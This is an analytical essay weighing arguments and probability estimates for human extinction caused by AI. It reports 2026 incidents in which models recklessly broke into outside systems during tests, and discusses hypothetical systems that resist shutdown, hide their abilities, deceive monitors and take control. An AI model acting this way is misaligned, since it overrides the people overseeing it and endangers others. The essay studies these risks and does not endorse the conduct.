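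MIRI argues that almost any lasting goal that an AI system's developers did not intend would give the system a reason to avoid being switched off, to stop people from changing its goals and to gather resources, because all of these would help it achieve the goal. This is called instrumental convergence. For example, if a machine's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be.

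In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that make the idea more precise. In a simple case, a system can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and be able to reach any of nine others. If it valued the ten outcomes at random, there would be a nine in ten chance that it had to stay on to reach its favourite. With *n* outcomes, the probability is 1 − 1/*n*, which approaches certainty as *n* grows. The theorems cover more complicated decisions and don't require random values. They show that, for any set of values, most ways of shuffling them among the outcomes make it best to keep more options open.

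But training doesn't shuffle the values of outcomes at random. Developers can reward a system for stopping when told to, which makes that outcome worth far more than the others. Keeping options open also falls far short of overpowering humanity. Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that the idea is too vague to have made meaningful predictions and that its best interpretation describes AI behaviour poorly.

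Accidents in 2026 provide some evidence of how real models treat obstacles. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

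MIRI's account partly fits these incidents. The models kept going despite signs that the systems were real and despite the boundaries of the test. But they were pursuing tasks that people had given them, and a system with secret long-term aims would have had a reason to hide what it was doing. Arepo criticises the use of instrumental convergence to explain the similar attack on Hugging Face. A simpler explanation is that developers trained the models to finish tasks but did not train them well enough to stop. The incidents are more worrying as evidence about safeguards, since a simple configuration mistake let a model out of its test environment.

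### Pinker and Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate about superintelligence. Pinker declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, and instead set out his objections in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He stood by his view that most extinction scenarios are preposterous, including one in which a machine uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

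Steven Pinker argues that the fear of AI seeking power confuses intelligence with motivation. In a passage from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that also appears in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he compares it to worrying that jets, having surpassed eagles at flying, will someday swoop down and seize our cattle. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him saying that AI dystopias project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He thinks natural selection produced the despot's desire for power in one species of primate, and that intelligent systems in general need not have it.

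Readers who discussed *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a post about an earlier exchange in 2022, answered this with instrumental convergence. A system can seek power without wanting it for its own sake, if power helps with whatever it is already trying to do. Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't create goals, but AI companies are supplying them. The reassuring comparison with jets doesn't fit an agent told to raise a company's profits, because a jet has no goals.

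Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, first addresses Pinker's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity of power. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a compelling reason to think progress will stop just before it reaches human level. He notes that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023. He also cites studies in which mental abilities rise and fall together in rats, primates and birds, and says the same is true of AI models, since the models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

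This is a good defence of the capability claim, but it doesn't address what a more capable system would aim at. A general ability to solve problems could serve any aim, including doing what people ask. According to Robbins's satirical summary, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Alexander believes that a machine can have goals beyond those its builders intended. His argument therefore depends on training going wrong, not on intelligence bringing a drive for power. Whether training goes wrong depends on how developers build models, which Pinker's point about primates doesn't address.

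### What it would take to win

An AI with a motive to cause human extinction would also need the means. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do almost two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI compares a conflict between humanity and such a system to one between an eleventh-century army and a modern army.

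MIRI grants that technology wouldn't advance ten thousand times as fast, because experiments take time, as they do in automated AI research. But it argues that a fast thinker could plan more carefully, replace many tests with simulations, and work with very small machines or microbes, on which experiments run faster. Pinker's point about observation and experiment applies here. Nobody knows how far a superintelligence could get by thinking harder about existing data.

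The system would also need electricity, chips and repairs, all of which depend on people. According to Robbins, Pinker treats this dependence as protection against an apocalypse, while Alexander believes that people will hand over the power. An AI that relied on people for electricity would soon lose it if it killed everyone in 2026. The protection would weaken as robots learned to do the work, and a system could wait for that. Language models still do badly on questions about physical space, so for now the dependence on people is one of the stronger obstacles to a takeover that ends in extinction.

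Developers and governments would presumably try to stop a dangerous system. MIRI expects the system to conceal its abilities and make itself either undetectable or indispensable before it acted. It could prepare many attempts at once, and only one would need to work. But this scenario assumes that the system is already extremely good at deception when it first tries it. Less skilled systems might try sooner and get caught. MIRI responds that catching a system doesn't make it safe, and that a cautious company that halted would still have less cautious competitors.

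A takeover might not require a single superintelligence, if Cappelen and colleagues are right that millions of systems with roughly human ability could be enough. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* raises the question of whether systems with different goals would keep one another in check. Copies of one model are unlikely to do so reliably, because they have the same parameters and probably the same faults. Models from rival companies might, but this would protect people only if some of those models acted in people's interests.

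### From defeat to extinction

An AI that had overpowered humanity could still leave people alive. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asks why a superintelligence that saw people as a threat would exterminate them when it could negotiate, manipulate them, deter them or make itself impossible to control. It could also move away from Earth, since the planet holds a tiny part of the solar system's matter and energy.

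MIRI gives three reasons to expect extinction. People depend on land, water, air and sunlight, which a superintelligent machine could put to other uses. People could also build a rival superintelligence, so killing them would remove that threat. And even a machine that didn't treat people as a threat could kill them as a side effect of its building projects, much as construction workers destroy the crabgrass on a site without paying attention to it.

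The argument about rivals is the hardest for Kornetzke to answer, because a machine that moved to the asteroids would leave behind people who could build a rival. But the machine could prevent that without killing anyone, by controlling the supply of chips. Several of Kornetzke's alternatives, such as the machine making itself impossible to control, would still permanently end human control, which is enough for the harm claim.

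The third argument depends on exponential growth. MIRI suggests that self-copying machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months through waste products and heat. If we ignore climate feedbacks, warming the planet by 10°C would take extra heat equal to about 16% of the sunlight it absorbs, or roughly a thousand times the energy people use today. Reaching that level would take ten doublings, so the industry would have to double about every two weeks to do it within a few months. It would also need a new source of energy such as fusion, because solar panels on the ground mostly capture sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. Warming of 10°C would probably not kill everybody. The scenario is physically possible, but it assumes technology far beyond anything that machines could take over from people.

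Economists have a reason for hope in comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger side gains more by taking what the weaker side has. Once people had cars, they stopped feeding horses in exchange for work and turned the surplus horses into glue. But the example also suggests that extinction isn't certain. Horses survived in smaller numbers because people were fond of them, so even a slight concern for human beings might lead an AI to keep some of them alive.

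### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Critics such as Marcus ask exactly how an AI would kill everyone. The usual reply is that someone playing chess against Stockfish can predict that they will lose without predicting Stockfish's moves. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks his audience to imagine the world as a larger chessboard on which machines eventually make better moves than people.

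Chess ratings show why this reasoning works for chess. If one player's rating is *d* points below the other's, the weaker player's expected share of the points is:

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A chess player rated 800 Elo points below their opponent should score about 1%. The Elo formula can predict this without any information about openings or tactics because the ratings summarise results from thousands of earlier games, all of which began from equal positions and followed the same rules. There are no such records for conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence. People would also start with an advantage, since they own the power stations, factories and weapons, and a weaker player with a large enough head start can beat a stronger one. In some games, greater intelligence doesn't help at all. Anyone who plays noughts and crosses correctly can force a draw, however intelligent their opponent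 is.

MIRI thinks the real world favours the stronger side even more than chess does, because it offers many more possible moves and people can't guard against them all. This is plausible where defenders must protect many weak points, as in computer security, but less so where success depends on slow physical work that others can see.

The reply that nobody has to say how the attack would work can also protect the argument from evidence, because refuting any particular scenario leaves the conclusion intact. *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025) compares asking what a superintelligence would do to ants asking, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills in 2025. If the answer is unknowable, confident predictions of extinction have as little support as confident reassurance. MIRI disagrees, arguing that most possible goals would be bad for us, just as most lottery tickets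 lose. But unlike the odds in a lottery, the odds that training will produce each possible goal are unknown.

Detailed extinction scenarios attract the criticism that they are too specific. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with one ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones to kill the survivors. A story this specific is unlikely to come true in every detail, but that doesn't make extinction equally unlikely, since AI might cause it in many other ways.

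A scenario is useful for identifying which abilities to watch. The *AI 2027* ending requires an AI that can design a weapon whose effects nobody can treat in time, deceive the people monitoring it, command large numbers of drones, and keep an industrial economy running without human workers. Researchers can measure progress on each ability separately. The chess analogy is a fair answer to the claim that AI must be safe if nobody can describe in detail how it would cause extinction, but it can't replace evidence that AI is gaining the advantage the analogy assumes.

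### People who use AI to make weapons

A person who wanted to kill on a huge scale could use an AI that had no harmful aims of its own. An AI that always did as its user asked would make this easier, so solving inner alignment wouldn't prevent such misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users sometimes get around the refusals, and anyone who can download a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing.

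This route may need only a system that is very strong in one field. Biology causes the most concern because a disease can spread by itself. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, do skilled laboratory work and avoid detection. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the laboratory work in a randomised trial of 153 novices. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

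The trial is a reason not to assume that a model that does well in written biology tests can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker, because knowing what to do is different from being able to do it. But the trial used models from the middle of 2025, and later ones are much more capable. A trial of this size can also miss a modest benefit. Trained biologists are a concern too, because one might lack only the specialist advice that a model could give.

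Going from mass death to extinction is harder for a human attacker than for a superintelligence. A disease would have to reach isolated communities and overcome every quarantine, vaccine and natural immunity. Very few people want to kill everyone, including themselves and the people they are fighting for. Governments that used AI to build weapons would usually want to survive the war. People could kill enormous numbers of others by misusing an AI well below superintelligence, but a disaster from which survivors could recover is much more likely than extinction.

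### Handing over control

People could also lose control gradually, through decisions that each seem reasonable. A company lets an AI approve loans because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes, and its competitors do the same to keep up. Soon AI systems are also choosing investments, advising ministers and planning military operations, because companies and politicians who insist on human judgement lose money or elections to those who don't. Fewer people then understand the work well enough to notice when something is wrong.

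Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so people can make demands of them. If machines filled all these roles, institutions could keep running while increasingly neglecting people's needs. In the worst case, AI-run companies would trade mainly with one another and use up the farmland and clean water that people need and machines don't. This would require large numbers of reliable expert-level AI systems and robots for the physical work, but not a superintelligence or a machine that hates people.

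This route also depends on people continuing to go along with it. Voters can demand laws that keep certain decisions in human hands, and owners can switch off a system that stops serving them. The route becomes dangerous if competition deters people from taking such steps until those in charge no longer have the knowledge or power to do so. Humans would then have lost control, but they would go extinct only if the machines then took what people need to live.

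Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), give a reason to expect this to take time. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable it is. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to retrain its staff, settle who is liable for errors and connect the system to its records. The three researchers also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

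Their argument is strongest for gradual loss of control, because that would happen through the same institutions. Slow adoption gives people time to decide which powers to keep, but they may use that time badly, and a slow handover can still be hard to reverse. Slow adoption offers less protection against someone making a weapon, who needs no organisation's approval, or against a system that breaks into computers. The models that entered outside companies' systems in 2026 did so even though those companies hadn't adopted them. Kapoor and his co-authors call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks. Strengthening it would help against these threats too, since measures such as better disease surveillance and more secure computers work whether the attacker is a person or a machine.

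### How much capability each route needs

The table below roughly compares the routes. The middle columns list the conditions for each route to begin, and the last column gives the main reason it might not cause extinction.

| Route | AI it needs | What else has to happen | Why it might stop short of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misaligned system overpowers humanity | Superintelligence, or close to it | Training gives it broad, lasting aims, and safeguards miss them | It may have no need to kill everyone |
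| Many misaligned copies take control | Expert-level systems in very large numbers | People give them weapons or vital industries, and the copies cooperate | They may still depend on human labour |
| People use AI to make weapons | A system very strong in one field | Somebody wants mass death and gets the materials and skills | Some people are likely to survive |
| Institutions hand over control | Reliable expert-level systems, plus robots | Competition stops people from taking decisions back | Machines may leave people enough to live on |

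Only the first route clearly needs superintelligence, so doubts about superintelligence, such as Newport's, are weaker objections to the other three. But extinction is also harder to cause by those three routes, because causing a catastrophe takes much less capability than making sure nobody survives it.

None of the routes requires an intelligence explosion, which supports Noah Smith's doubt that the safety debate should focus on one. A model that improves steadily can still become good enough to help make a weapon, and institutions can hand over control to systems that people built in the ordinary way. A misaligned superintelligence would be no safer if it took ten years to arrive instead of one. An explosion would, however, leave less time to respond. Slower progress would give developers more chances to discover harmful aims in weaker systems, but it would also give companies and governments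 longer to become dependent on AI.

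## How the two claims combine into a probability of extinction

People who estimate the risk of extinction from AI usually give a single number, which many in the industry call p(doom). Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is an example. A single number doesn't show how much of the estimate comes from the capability claim and how much from the harm claim. To separate them, list the levels of capability that AI might reach by a chosen date. For each level, multiply the chance that AI gets that far and no further by the chance of extinction if it does. Then add up the results:

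*P*(extinction) = Σ *P*(level) × *P*(extinction | level)

The symbol Σ means "add up over all the levels", and the vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the conditional probability of extinction given that AI has reached that level. The levels must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. The levels must also cover every kind of AI because, as *ASI existential risk* points out, superintelligence would raise the same concerns whether or not it came from language models.

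### Two low estimates with different causes

Suppose three people, A, B and C, each estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They consider three levels of AI capability: about the same as today's, as good as the best experts at everything, and far beyond any human. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Highest level reached | A: chance of level | A: extinction if reached | B: chance of level | B: extinction if reached | C: chance of level | C: extinction if reached |
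|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About today's | 20% | 0.1% | 70% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Expert at everything | 30% | 2% | 20% | 2% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Far beyond human | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| **Total risk** | | **10.6%** | | **2.5%** | | **1.2%** |

A's total consists of 0.02% from the lowest level, 0.6% from the middle one and 10% from the highest. For A, B and C, nearly all the risk comes from AI far beyond human ability.

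B and C both think the risk is a few per cent at most, but for different reasons. B agrees with A about how dangerous each level of capability would be but doubts that AI will reach the more dangerous ones. C expects the same progress as A but thinks people would very probably survive it.

Now suppose that AI does reach the highest level. A and B both put the risk at 20%, while C puts it at 2%. Progress in AI can therefore settle the dispute between A and B, but A and C would still disagree by a factor of ten. To resolve that disagreement, they would need evidence about what aims training produces, how well safeguards work and what a hostile system could do.

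B's large jump would be consistent, because the 2.5% already includes a 10% chance of ending up at 20%. In his 2023 essay *Predictable Updating About AI Risk*, Joseph Carlsmith concluded from this that someone who can already tell that much smarter machines would frighten them should worry now, in proportion to how likely they think such machines are.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith had earlier produced the best-known estimate of this kind. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021, he estimated the chance that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

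| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
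| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

If Carlsmith had been certain of the first premise, the capability claim, his total would have risen only from about 5% to about 8%. If he had also been certain about the incentives, it would have been just under 10%. Most of his optimism came from the next three premises, which concern harm. Someone who now thinks he underestimated AI progress therefore can't get a very high figure from his model without also changing his estimates about alignment or how far a failure would spread.

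In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Taken literally, that is slightly more than he would get by raising the first two premises to 100% and leaving the others unchanged, so he must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the others. His numbers are too rough to be strong evidence of this, but the direction of the change is informative.

Carlsmith's estimate also differs from an estimate of extinction because it includes outcomes that some people would survive. *Summary*, an outline of his argument, compares people under powerful AI to chimpanzees living under humans, and calls this "perhaps as bad as extinction". A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions was closer to 50% than 99%. At 50%, Carlsmith's original 5% would imply about a 2.5% chance of a takeover that kills billions, and a lower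 chance of extinction. On the other hand, he considered only misaligned systems that seek power, so his estimate leaves out the risk from people using AI to make weapons.

### The same test on four layers of protection

Cappelen and colleagues instead calculate the risk from how likely each of their four ways to survive is to fail. They compare the process to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias, which stand for a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight. The tossing stops if a coin lands heads, which means humanity survives, and humanity is destroyed if all four land tails.

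The paper gives five invented characters different views about the coins. The first two coins concern capability and the last two concern harm, so multiplying each pair separately repeats the test applied to Carlsmith. The middle column below shows what each character would believe after learning that extremely powerful AI had arrived.

| Character | Both plateaus fail | Alignment and oversight then fail | Humanity is destroyed |
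|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

If powerful AI arrived, the strong optimist's estimate would rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. The moderate optimist's would rise from about 6% to 25%. The alignment fan's would rise only from about 22% to 30%, because the alignment fan already expected powerful AI. The characters' estimates would still range from 1% to 81%, so most of their disagreement would remain even if they agreed completely about capability.

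Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a risk below 5% is hard to defend. Someone who thinks a plateau is 80% likely still gives extremely powerful AI a 20% chance, and must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work to keep the total below 5%. The arithmetic is right, but the figure covers several thousand years and includes outcomes in which people survive but lose their autonomy. Spread evenly over two thousand years, a 5% risk is less than 0.03% per decade. Nobody expects an even spread, but the calculation shows why a figure for millennia can't be compared directly with Hubinger's figure for ten years.

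Two of the paper's other numbers need correcting. A "hesitant pessimist" who gives every layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working should get a risk between 32% and 81%, but the paper gives the lower end as 24%. The paper also says the strong optimist rates humanity's chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does. Their estimates of survival differ by a factor of only about three, and 6,561 is the ratio between their estimates of the risk of extinction.

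### Surveys of researchers

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is an opinion about policy, and someone could hold it whether they put the risk of extinction at 2% or 50%.

The same month, researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers a survey question about existential risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median estimate of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of the models' estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts disagree far more. The models' agreement is poor evidence that they are right, because they learned from much the same text, which includes the experts' published estimates.

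Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average estimate of 50.5% before it began. The audience was self-selected, and the organisers had changed the question slightly by adding the word "unimpeded".

The human answers used for comparison in both studies come from a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. They contacted people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of the total. One question asked for the probability, with no deadline, that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who received and answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures. For a version limited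 to the next hundred years, the mean was 14.4%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

Another question in the survey comes closer to isolating the harm claim. It asked respondents to assume that AI could outperform humans at all tasks, and to judge how good or bad the long-run result would be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" result such as extinction. Across the survey's different wordings, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that serious ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

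The answers about capability were even more sensitive to wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047. When asked about machines fully automating every occupation, they moved the date to 2116. The two questions differ, but not in a way that easily explains a 69-year gap. Many respondents had probably never worked out a consistent view, so the survey shows that concern about extinction was common among AI researchers in 2023, but not how large the risk was.

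### Why forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers from its 2022 tournament, the one in which forecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and most of the rest were specialists in particular risks. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams for several months, with prizes for good arguments and accurate predictions. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction.

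| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | AI experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |

Months of argument barely reduced the disagreement between the groups. Both thought a catastrophe, a category that includes extinction, was at least four times as likely as extinction itself, so they expected most such catastrophes to leave survivors.

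The superforecasters' poor record on benchmarks is a reason to distrust their view of capability, but correcting that view might not change their conclusion much. Suppose a superforecaster gave dangerous AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2100 and put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%. If they became certain that dangerous AI would arrive, their estimate would rise to about 1.5%, half of the experts' median. To reach a high figure, they would also have to think that dangerous AI was more likely to cause extinction.

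The institute then looked for the source of the disagreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it recruited 22 people from opposite sides. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants spent weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group changed its estimate much. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer to that would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

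A question about capability was unlikely to do much better. If the sceptics had agreed with the concerned group about harm, they could have reached their estimate of 0.12% only by giving dangerous AI less than a 0.6% chance of arriving this century. A sceptic who gave it even a 10% chance must have put the risk of catastrophe, once it arrived, at about 1%. Most of the sceptics must have been closer to C than to B in the invented example.

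Timing explained some of the remaining disagreement. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group gave 40%. Many sceptics evidently expected AI to transform the world slowly enough for people to respond, at least in this century. The slowness could come from slow progress in AI or from slow adoption, so this part of the disagreement concerns both claims.

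MIRI's position is almost entirely about harm. MIRI holds that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". That is a conditional probability well above one half, and it would be the same even if nobody built such a system for fifty years. In the table of three levels, MIRI would replace A's 20% in the bottom row with a far higher number.

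### How Irving and Gowers reach their views

Individual researchers have given much higher figures this year than the survey medians. In September, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In October, Alex Turner, who proved the theorems about keeping options open, said AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). He added that the result "depends on what we do next". Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to a note in Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

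Williams's 70% estimate assumes there is no slowdown. His overall estimate could be much lower, but readers can't work it out from the 70% alone. For example, if he thought a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind and was then chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, has explained his reasoning at greater length. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) writes that there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, and that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide whether it does. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. He bases it on his view that several basic debates about AI remain open and will probably stay open until it is too late to act on the answers, which is also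 why he wants a pause now.

Irving thinks an AI would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). It would have to hack into computers and move between them, persuade people to act for it, hide its thoughts, and plan and coordinate with other agents. He argues that AI companies deliberately train for skills very close to these. This is mainly an argument about capability, and the summer's hacking incidents support part of it. It offers less explanation of why a system would use these skills to kill people, or how it would manage without human labour afterwards.

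Unresolved debates also don't by themselves imply a 50% chance of extinction. Suppose there are three independent debates, and each side is equally likely to be right. The chance of extinction is 12.5% if it requires the pessimists to be right in all three, and 87.5% if one is enough. Irving's 50% therefore depends more on a judgement about how the debates combine than on the fact that they are unresolved.

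The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes similar uncertainty as a reason to give no number. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes how he came to the subject. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He later asked Gowers to advise his new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and Gowers agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be. Until then, Gowers had worried more about climate change and had avoided the subject of AI risk, partly because he feared what he might feel obliged to do about it.

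Gowers sorts the arguments into layers. The bottom layer holds the objections most people think of first, the next holds the usual replies, and so on. He admits that until recently his own objections came from the bottom layer. In January 2025, in a recorded but unpublished conversation with Yudkowsky, he argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He has since read more, including the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which he found better than he had expected. His old objection concerned the harm claim, so the year's mathematical results could not have refuted it, however much they impressed him.

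He does calculate that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. The calculation works without an estimate of the total risk, because that reduction saves the same expected number of lives whether the risk was 2% or 50%. It still needs some reason to think the mathematicians' work would have that effect, which is also hard to estimate.

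### The trouble with multiplying stages

Dividing a question into stages can make the estimated probability too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six obstacles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of getting past each one, which multiplies to about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination the following year. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has overcome the first three obstacles is probably stronger than expected, so his chances of getting past the later ones should be much higher. People who estimate a probability for each stage seldom raise the later ones enough.

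Carlsmith asked readers to assume the earlier premises at every step, which is the right procedure but hard to follow. By his fifth premise, readers have to imagine a world in which misaligned AI is already in use and has done more than a trillion dollars of damage, so the safeguards that reassure them today have failed. If they still answer with today's world in mind, their estimates of the overall probability will be too low.

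The number of stages can also affect the result. Someone who is unsure about every stage and answers 50% each time will get 25% from two stages, 6.25% from four and 1.6% from six. The same person could get a high probability of extinction by listing many separate routes to it and giving each a modest chance. A person whose answer changes this much with how the question is divided doesn't yet have a stable estimate. One way to check is to estimate the total directly, then by stages, and look for the reason if the two disagree.

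### Why the claims are not independent

Another objection is that capability and harm influence each other. The formula allows for this because it uses the chance of extinction at each level of capability, not an average over all levels. But people often estimate the probabilities of the two claims separately and multiply them, which gives the wrong answer if both claims depend on the same third factor.

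The speed of progress is an obvious candidate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by the deadline and a 30% chance of causing extinction if it does. With slow progress, the figures are 20% and 5%, because developers have longer to find faults. The correct total is:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 12.5%

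Averaging each probability before multiplying gives a 50% chance of superintelligence and a 17.5% chance of extinction if it arrives, for a combined risk of only 8.75%. That is too low, because superintelligence is most likely to arrive in the same circumstances that make it most dangerous.

This also complicates the case of A and B. If superintelligence arrived in this second example, the chance that progress was fast would rise to 80%, and the chance of extinction would be 25%, not 17.5%. Evidence about capability can therefore change the estimate of harm. C might have good reason to go above 2% if the highest level arrived in 2028 after a sudden acceleration, and less reason if it arrived in 2090.

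A more direct link appears in Irving's list, where a model that gets better at hiding its thoughts is both more capable and harder to oversee. Other links work in the opposite direction. More capable AI could help researchers find harmful aims in other systems, as Carlsmith hopes, and visible danger could persuade governments to stop development before the highest level. Nobody knows how these effects balance, so a careful estimate has to account for how AI reaches each level as well as whether it does.

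### Numbers without a record behind them

Some critics reject any attempt to estimate the probability of extinction. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. He thinks that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", the public takes it for an expert measurement. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise complains that the number sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

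Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises, much as an engineer multiplies the probabilities of successive failures to estimate the chance of an accident at a nuclear power station. The engineer can take many of those probabilities from records of pump and valve failures, but Carlsmith's 40% for his third premise has no such source. Nobody can check whether events that Hubinger calls 10% likely happen a tenth of the time, and nobody could check a forecast of extinction after it came true.

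The figures also lose their conditions when people repeat them. Hubinger's figure was for the next decade, but Shendruk's essay presents it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has told audiences both that a 10% chance within 20 years would be reasonable and that he thinks the risk is more than 50%, as MIRI's collection of quotations shows. He has explained that the higher figure is his own view and that he lowers it to take account of colleagues who are less worried. Giving either figure is defensible, but a newspaper that prints only one misleads readers about what he thinks.

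*The AI Risk Spectrum* replies that although nobody has an objective probability of doom, subjective estimates still help set priorities. Governments have to decide how much to spend on threats that have never happened, and refusing to estimate the probability of such a threat tends to have the same effect as estimating it at zero. This is a good argument for treating the risk as more than negligible, but it gives no reason to prefer 10% to 3% or 30%. A policy that makes sense at only one of those figures is therefore poorly justified.

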